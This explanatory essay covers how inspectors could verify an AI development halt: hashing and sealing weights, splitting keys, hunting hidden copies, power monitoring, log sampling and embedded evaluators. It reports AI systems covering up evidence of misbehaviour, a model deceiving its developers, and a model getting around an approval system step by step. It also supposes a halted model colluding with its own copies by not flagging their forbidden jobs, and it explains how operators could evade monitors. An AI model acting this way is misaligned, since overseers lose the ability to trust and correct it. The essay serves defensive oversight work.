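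A wipe is most useful when a data center switches to other work, for instance when a developer stops running a halted model and wants to reuse the chips. If inspectors also record all the data that enters the site afterwards, they have good reason to believe that the model hasn't been copied back. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes such a record. The operator would store all the traffic for a year, and the inspectors would keep only short fingerprints of it, which they could use later to check that the operator hadn't altered anything. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, the drives would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center.

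### Fixing which file is meant

A developer ordered to seal its model could hand over a different one. Cryptographic hashing, which already protects software downloads and digital signatures, can reveal a later switch. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. If the developer gives a regulator the hash on the day of the halt, the regulator can later check that the sealed file is the same one, without having seen the weights.

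Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require developers to register hashes of every checkpoint, and of the training data used between checkpoints, with at least one independent body. This would help account for checkpoints that an order about "the model" tends to miss. It works only if registration starts before the halt, when the developer has less reason to leave anything out.

A hash doesn't establish that the registered file is the dangerous model, because a developer could register a weaker checkpoint and keep the real one. To check, inspectors could run the file on questions from the test that triggered the halt and compare its answers with the recorded ones. Small rounding differences between chips can change a model's output, but Cankaya argues that an exact match is possible even on different hardware. The developer would have to record details such as the software version and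 how many requests the chips were processing together.

Hashes are also unreliable for finding hidden copies, because altering a single weight gives the file a new hash and leaves the model working as well as before.

Neither side will trust a hash calculated on a computer that the other built. Cankaya proposes using three small, isolated computers from separate supply chains, one trusted by the developer's side, one by the inspectors' and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if all three computers produce it. Engineers have used a similar principle to build devices for inspecting nuclear warheads, which give inspectors a yes or no without revealing a warhead's design.

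### Locking the file and dividing the key

A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, so the custodian of an encrypted 2-terabyte file mainly has to protect those 32 bytes. Deleting every copy of the key has the same effect as deleting the encrypted file. But a key is even easier to copy than a model, since it fits on a slip of paper.

Inspectors therefore need to watch the sealing from the beginning. They would load the weights onto an isolated machine, check the hash and have the machine generate a new key. After encrypting the file, they would decrypt it once to confirm that it contains the model, because an encrypted model looks like random noise. They would then divide the key among its holders and wipe the machine. An erasure proof suits the wipe well because there is only one machine, which the inspectors can open up beforehand and keep off every network.

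Whoever the holders are, they need to divide the key so that no single part is useful. They can do this with Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It lets any k of n holders recover the key, while k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. Cutting the key into pieces works less well, because each piece reveals some of the key and losing one makes the rest useless.

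For a 2-of-3 split, the method uses a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line starts, and each holder gets one point further along. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret, but one holder can't, because any number of lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is 7. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock with 11 hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 12 becomes 1 and 22 becomes 0. The machine picks a random slope, say 5, and computes three shares.

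| Holder | Position on the line | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 + 5 × 1 = 12 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 7 + 5 × 2 = 17 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 7 + 5 × 3 = 22 | 0 |

If A and B cooperate, they can see that the line rises from 1 to 6 in one step, so its slope is 5. Going back one step from A's share gives the secret, 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the 11-hour clock. If A and C cooperate instead, they see the line go from 1 to 0, which is the same as 11 on this clock, in two steps, so they also get a slope of 5 and a secret of 7.

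A alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 1 on the clock. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 1, 1 with a slope of 0, 2 with a slope of 10, and so on for all eleven numbers. Since the machine chose the slope at random, each is equally likely, so A has learned nothing about the secret, and no amount of computing power changes this. The principle is the same for a real key, which needs a clock with more than 2^256 hours, and for a split that requires three holders, which uses a curve that takes three points to fix.

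Splitting the key protects it only until the holders combine the parts to open the file. Whoever controls the machine they use can then copy both the key and the weights, and splitting the key again does not affect those copies. Sealing is therefore most reliable for a model that nobody opens.

### Secure chips and physical seals

One way to protect an unsealed model is to run it in a secure enclave, a part of a chip that keeps its contents hidden from the rest of the computer and from the computer's owner. An enclave can also issue a signed statement of what software it is running. The key holders could then release their parts of the key only to an enclave running approved software.

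Testing a model inside an enclave has worked on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. Anthropic put a model into an enclave, and the institute added a private set of biology questions. Neither side could see what the other had supplied, and each could approve or refuse every computation. The evaluation took less than two hours.

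Running a frontier model this way is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the secure mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, whereas a model the size of Kimi K3 needs dozens. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the enclaves in Intel and AMD processors, and have recently broken Nvidia's at low cost, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. A developer that owns the building has plenty of time for such attacks, so enclaves are much better at keeping out an ordinary intruder than at restraining the chips' owner.

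*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes purpose-built hardware to hold weights, which could support verifiable promises about who has access to them. It doesn't present this as a complete solution.

A model that nobody needs to run doesn't require any of this technology. Inspectors can put the encrypted drive in a safe, close it with numbered seals that break when someone opens the door, and point a camera at it. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will ever give full assurance against a highly capable opponent, and would add sensors or guards from different countries. Guarding one safe costs little, though, and a thief who gets past the seals still needs the decryption key. Seals can't show whether somebody copied the weights before the drive went into the safe.

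### Looking for undeclared copies

To begin the search for other copies, the developer lists every place that has held the weights, including backups and outside hosts, and inspectors compare the list with the access logs. Each copy in the logs should have a matching sealed file or record of deletion. This works well for finding forgotten copies and copies that an employee made without permission. It is much weaker against a dishonest company, which controls its own logs. The company could make later tampering detectable by sending an outsider a hash of the logs every day, but if it starts on the day of the halt, the hashes can't show whether the logs were altered in the months before.

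Good security makes the inventory more believable, because an inventory is worth little if thousands of staff could have downloaded the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, warns that many people can end up with access to a model's weights because many teams help build it. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, for as long as they need it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would keep weights in isolated networks, each within a single building and with a limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. If a developer had followed such rules since training, inspectors would have to investigate only a few ways a copy could have left.

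People are the other source of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective, with strong precedents. They work better when more people know the secret. If each person who knows about a hidden copy has a 5% chance of reporting it in any year, the chance of at least one report within a year is 64% with 20 people and 10% with two. One or two people can hide a copy on a drive, but using the model for serious research requires engineers, data center staff and someone to pay for the electricity.

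Inspectors have a similar advantage when looking for hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, explains that large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs so much space and equipment. Scher and colleagues would look for undeclared chips by combining supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work and short-notice inspections.

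The 2-terabyte model is too big for the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, but the owner can halve its size by storing each weight in one byte instead of two, usually with only a modest loss of quality. It then fits on 13. Monitoring large sites therefore can't stop a small group from running a single copy, which could still be very dangerous if the model specializes in designing biological weapons.

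Someone could also run a hidden copy inside a declared data center, under cover of permitted work. Measuring electricity is an appealing check because inspectors can do it from outside the chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU and taught a monitor to recognize idling and inference. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. However, the monitor can fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the reference recording.

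Power monitoring is one of the few methods that researchers have tested on real AI chips, but it would be better at catching a developer retraining a deleted model than one running a hidden copy. A hidden copy does inference, which the monitor is trained to accept. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) adds that a power meter can't confirm that the declared work took place. Inspectors would have to check that separately, for example by re-running a sample of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines such partial re-running alongside physical measurements of chips.

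None of these methods has to be certain to catch a cheat. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If a hidden copy saves a developer the $300 million cost of retraining the model, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it, the penalty must exceed $1.5 billion. A large government could impose that on a company. Penalising another government is harder, since it may care more about the model's military value than about any fine.

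Deterrence also requires inspectors to tell cheating from accidents. A mismatched hash may result from fraud, a faulty disk or a mistake in the inspectors' own software. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if one side treats every error as a violation, while a side that can blame every discrepancy on a malfunction has little to fear. The parties would need to run the system for a while to learn how often it gives false alarms, and agree beforehand how much more the developer must reveal each time an explanation fails.

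## Checking that a retained model is used only as permitted

Nobody runs a sealed model, so inspectors only have to check that it stays sealed. If a developer may keep running a halted model for listed purposes, inspectors also have to check how staff use it day to day.

Suppose a regulator lets a company use a retained model for safety research, testing and software repairs on an isolated cluster of 640 chips, which can run ten copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 at 64 chips each. Inspectors have to establish where the model runs, how much it runs and what staff use it for. They can measure the first two, but the third is much harder to judge. These checks cover only the copies that the company admits to having, since a hidden copy would leave no trace in the cluster's records.

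### Accounting for the chips

In a 30-day month, the cluster has 640 × 24 × 30 = 460,800 chip-hours available. The company has to account for all of them as recorded jobs, idle time or maintenance. If its records add up to 450,048, then 10,752 chip-hours are missing, enough to run one copy of the model for a week.

Inspectors can compare the records with electricity use and network traffic, which are harder to falsify. The AI Futures Project suggests auditors could check computing power directly with network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing along a cable. It warns that this could expose the data of a company's customers, but that is less of a concern on a cluster that serves no customers.

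The sums can balance even if the company cheats. Staff could record a permitted job as taking ten hours when it took six, then use the other four to design the next model. Accounting still limits how much forbidden work they can do. Even if all the work on the 640 chips were forbidden, only ten copies of the model would be doing it, compared with about 1,500 that could run on 100,000 chips left idle by a halt. A regulator who doubts that anyone can judge purposes reliably should therefore set a low limit on chips.

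### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Inspectors need a log to know what the jobs were. The company can send every request through a gateway, a computer that passes a request to the model only after recording it. The gateway also records the answer, the user, the stated purpose and the computing power used.

A hash chain makes the log hard to alter later. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 300, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 301. Correcting entry 301 changes its own hash, so entry 302 must be corrected too, and so on up to the newest entry. If the inspectors receive the newest hash every hour, the company has at most an hour to alter an entry before they could detect the change.

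This protects only what the gateway has recorded. An engineer with direct access to the machines might send requests around the gateway, and the log will preserve a false statement of purpose without showing that it is false. The model itself may also be a threat. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that companies should treat the tools for observing these systems as critical to security. A model halted for deceiving its developers should certainly be unable to write to its own log.

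### Re-running a sample of jobs

Inspectors can test whether log entries are genuine by repeating some of the recorded jobs. They pick a job at random, load the registered weights onto a machine they trust, give the model the recorded input and compare its output with the one in the log. They also time the job, which would reveal if the company had recorded a six-hour job as taking ten hours. Repeating 1% of the work takes about 1% more computing power.

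A job in which the model used tools is harder to repeat, because the files and websites it consulted may have changed. The log has to include every response the model received from its tools, so that inspectors can feed the same responses back to it. Unless the company has also recorded its software settings exactly, it can blame a mismatch between the original and repeated outputs on rounding differences between chips, and the inspectors may not be able to prove otherwise.

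A more basic problem with re-running is that a forbidden job passes the test if its record is accurate. Someone still has to read the job and decide whether the rules allowed it.

### Restricting connections

Some forbidden uses require connections that the permitted ones don't. If the company cuts the cluster off from its code repositories and training machines, the model can't edit training code or launch experiments, and has to pass its suggestions to people. This removes much of the advantage of using the model for AI research.

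Slowing the links between groups of chips would also make it harder to train a retained model further. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while separate copies that answer requests have little need to communicate. The AI Futures Project wants governments to prepare ways of refitting data centers so that they can do only inference. This would stop the company from training the halted model further, but the company could still ask that model how to train the next one.

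A limit on outgoing data has to be much stricter here than one meant to stop theft of the weights. Plan A's limit of about one megabyte per second would allow 86 gigabytes out a day. At roughly four bytes per token, this is more than 20 billion tokens of text, which the company could use as training data. A limit of 10 megabytes a day would allow about 2.5 million tokens, which is very little for training a large model. Restricting connections works well against bulk data and automated experiments, but it does very little to keep ideas from getting out. Ten megabytes is still thousands of pages of text, and a description of a better training method might fit on one page, or a researcher could remember it.

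### Deciding what counts as AI research

The nine-month rule would require auditors to judge from a model's activity whether it was conducting or assisting with AI research. The AI Futures Project says this "seems doable with some iteration". That is plausible for easy cases, such as repairing a flaw in a web browser, which is not AI research, or choosing the data for the next pretraining run, which is.

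Many jobs are neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden. For example, an engineer might ask the model to fix a program that loads data for a safety experiment, while another team uses the same program for pretraining. Or a tester might have the model solve 5,000 mathematics problems, and the company might keep the solutions. Whether either job breaks the rules depends on how the result is later used, so reviewers also need to see project documents and talk to the engineers.

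Someone who wanted to hide a research project could also divide it into small requests that each look like ordinary programming, such as speeding up a calculation, explaining why an error rate rises after step 4,000, or tidying a table of results. Reviewers should therefore read everything one user or project did over, say, a week. OpenAI had a similar problem with the model that got around an approval system through steps that each looked acceptable.

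Automated reviewers can read far more than people can, but forbidden jobs may be so rare that most alarms are false. Suppose that 1,000 of a million jobs are forbidden, and that an AI reviewer flags 90% of them and 1% of the permitted ones. It flags 900 forbidden jobs and 9,990 permitted ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct, and people have to check nearly 11,000 jobs to find the 900 forbidden ones. The reviewer should be an older, better understood model, because a halted model might deliberately not flag forbidden jobs done by its own copies.

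The regulator can make checking easier by allowing only jobs it has approved in advance, each with a description and a limit on computing power. Reviewers then decide whether a job matches its description, which is usually simpler than deciding whether it counts as AI research. This would suit planned experiments on 640 chips but would be unworkable for a model that thousands of engineers use every day. For safety research, publishing the results could replace some of the reviewers' judgement.

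### How many jobs to check

Inspectors don't have to read every job. If a share p of all jobs is forbidden, a job drawn at random has a probability of 1 − p of being permitted. The probability that n random draws all turn out to be permitted is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of finding at least one forbidden job is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of jobs are forbidden and inspectors check 3,000 at random, the chance that at least one of those is forbidden is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. The total number of jobs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so checking 3,000 works about as well for a billion jobs as for a million.

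| Share of jobs that are forbidden | Chance of finding one by checking 3,000 | Jobs to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 26% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 3% | About 300,000 |

The method is good at catching frequent cheating but often misses cheating that is rare. If 0.001% of a company's jobs are forbidden and it runs a million jobs, ten are forbidden, which could be enough to matter if each is a long piece of research.

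The 95% figure also holds only if every job is in the log and the reviewer recognises any forbidden job. If half the forbidden jobs bypass the log, the chance falls to 78%. If reviewers also fail to recognise half of the forbidden jobs they read, it falls to 53%. If all the forbidden jobs bypass the log, the chance is zero however many entries the inspectors check. A clean result may then be worse than no inspection, because people will believe it.

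To estimate how often reviewers miss forbidden jobs, inspectors can secretly add some of their own to the sample and count how many the reviewers catch. They have no equally simple test for missing entries, so they have to rely on the chip accounts, the design of the gateway and what staff tell them.

The sample also has to be random, and neither side should choose the random numbers alone. If each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and they add the two together, neither can control which entries are drawn. The company must hand over the hash of the complete log before anyone draws the sample, or it could alter the entries that the inspectors are about to read.

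Finally, jobs can range from a five-second question to a week of work by many copies. Suppose a company puts all its forbidden research into a single job that uses 1% of the month's chip-hours. If inspectors randomly sample 3,000 of a million jobs, they have only a 0.3% chance of including it. If they pick 300 chip-hours at random and check what was running, they have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling by chip-hour is more likely than sampling by job to miss a short request for a clever idea, so it would be better to use both.

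Reading 3,000 short jobs at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or about a month's work for three people. If the jobs are longer and take an hour each, reading them in a month takes about nineteen people.

### Evaluators inside the companies

There is no public case of outsiders checking whether a halted model was used only for a list of permitted purposes. The closest arrangements began in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Both companies did so voluntarily, and the evaluators assess risks rather than monitor how staff use a particular model.

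Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had started receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Mowshowitz (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe how the terms differ.

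| Evaluator | What its staff may see | What it may publish | What the company may have redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Its findings; Anthropic has no veto | Material in preset categories, which Anthropic itself applies |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, samples of the model's work and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own assessment | Confidential information |
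| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Results on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
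| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds | Confidential information |

Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable". Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise but is still welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

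These terms let Transluce publish only about released models, which would be a serious problem in a halt. A halted model may never be released, as GPT-6.1 Astra was not, and Transluce could then publish nothing about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive an unredacted report, which is better than if only the managers whose decisions it concerns saw it.

The pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest to checking internal use. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control while staff are using them. A check of permitted use would also have to examine what staff tell the model to do. Apollo may talk to employees, but can publish what they tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.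 If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. An inspector of a halted model would need at least the right to disclose such refusals, because engineers may be the only people who know what a job was really for.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by a developer. The claim that staff have used a retained model only for the listed purposes would be a good one to test, since a single forbidden job would disprove it. Apollo also warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

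METR's work at Anthropic is evidence of what inside access can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Nobody without inside access could have made that correction. However, Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could pass on. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept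 secret.

Evaluators can also test the company's own controls, and in October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit.

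The objection about authority seems the most serious for a halted model, because a company might end inspectors' access just when they were about to find something. METR could make that public, and the embarrassment might deter a company in ordinary times, but perhaps not one with billions at stake. Amodei wants future legislation to include embedded evaluators, and Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support them. The AI Futures Project notes that a government agency with the power to compel audits may require an act of Congress. As for staffing, six people could read 3,000 short jobs a month in about half their working time, but would need a lot of help with long ones.

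### What rivals would need to see

A log of everything staff ask a frontier model also records company secrets, since the requests may contain unreleased code and the answers may contain new methods. Anthropic says it does not publish all its safety information because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Both reasons apply to such a log. If the halted model repairs software, for example, the log lists flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

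A domestic regulator can read the log under a duty of confidentiality. The AI Futures Project thinks that embedded auditors, backed by government enforcement, should be enough within one country. A rival company mostly wants to know that the halted company isn't gaining an advantage. If it trusts the auditor, it could rely on the total chip-hours, the number of jobs checked and the number that failed the check. The project also suggests representatives of other companies as possible auditors, but they would be a poor choice for reading the jobs because they could share the methods with their employers.

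A rival government has more reason to be suspicious, because the company, its auditor and its regulator may all be on the same side. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the draft's drawbacks, and hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later allow fewer inspections.

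Several methods reduce what inspectors learn. The hash chain lets a company commit to a log without showing it, then open only the sampled jobs. If inspectors sample 3,000 jobs out of a million, they see 0.3% of them. An AI reviewer can reduce this further. It could read the sampled jobs on an isolated machine that both sides have checked and answer yes or no for each, after which they would wipe the machine. The AI Futures Project notes that AI is especially suitable for private audits because its memory can be erased. The 3,000 answers come to 375 bytes, too little to leak much of a company's research. However, the company could plant text in its jobs to mislead the reviewer, so the inspectors would first have to test the reviewer against such tricks.

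A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could show that a recorded answer came from the registered model while keeping both the answer and the weights secret. For a large model, producing the proof takes far more computing power than producing the answer. A proof also can't show that a job was not AI research, because that isn't a mathematical statement. It could show at most that an agreed classifier had passed the job, and the classifier could be wrong. The AI Futures Project includes such proofs among the software tools that could strengthen domestic checks, along with signed statements from secure enclaves. It expects these tools to be hard to break without physically tampering with the machines. The group wants hardware such as network taps for international agreements, because a government could do that tampering.

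The fewer requests inspectors may read, the more they depend on an automated judgement of purpose, which is the least reliable part of the system. Rival governments would probably do better to measure things that don't require reading requests, such as the number and location of the chips and the data that leaves. In the example of the 640-chip cluster, Chinese inspectors could confirm, without seeing any requests, that an American company was running no more than the ten copies it had declared. If they suspected that those ten were helping to design the next model, they could ask for a limit of two.
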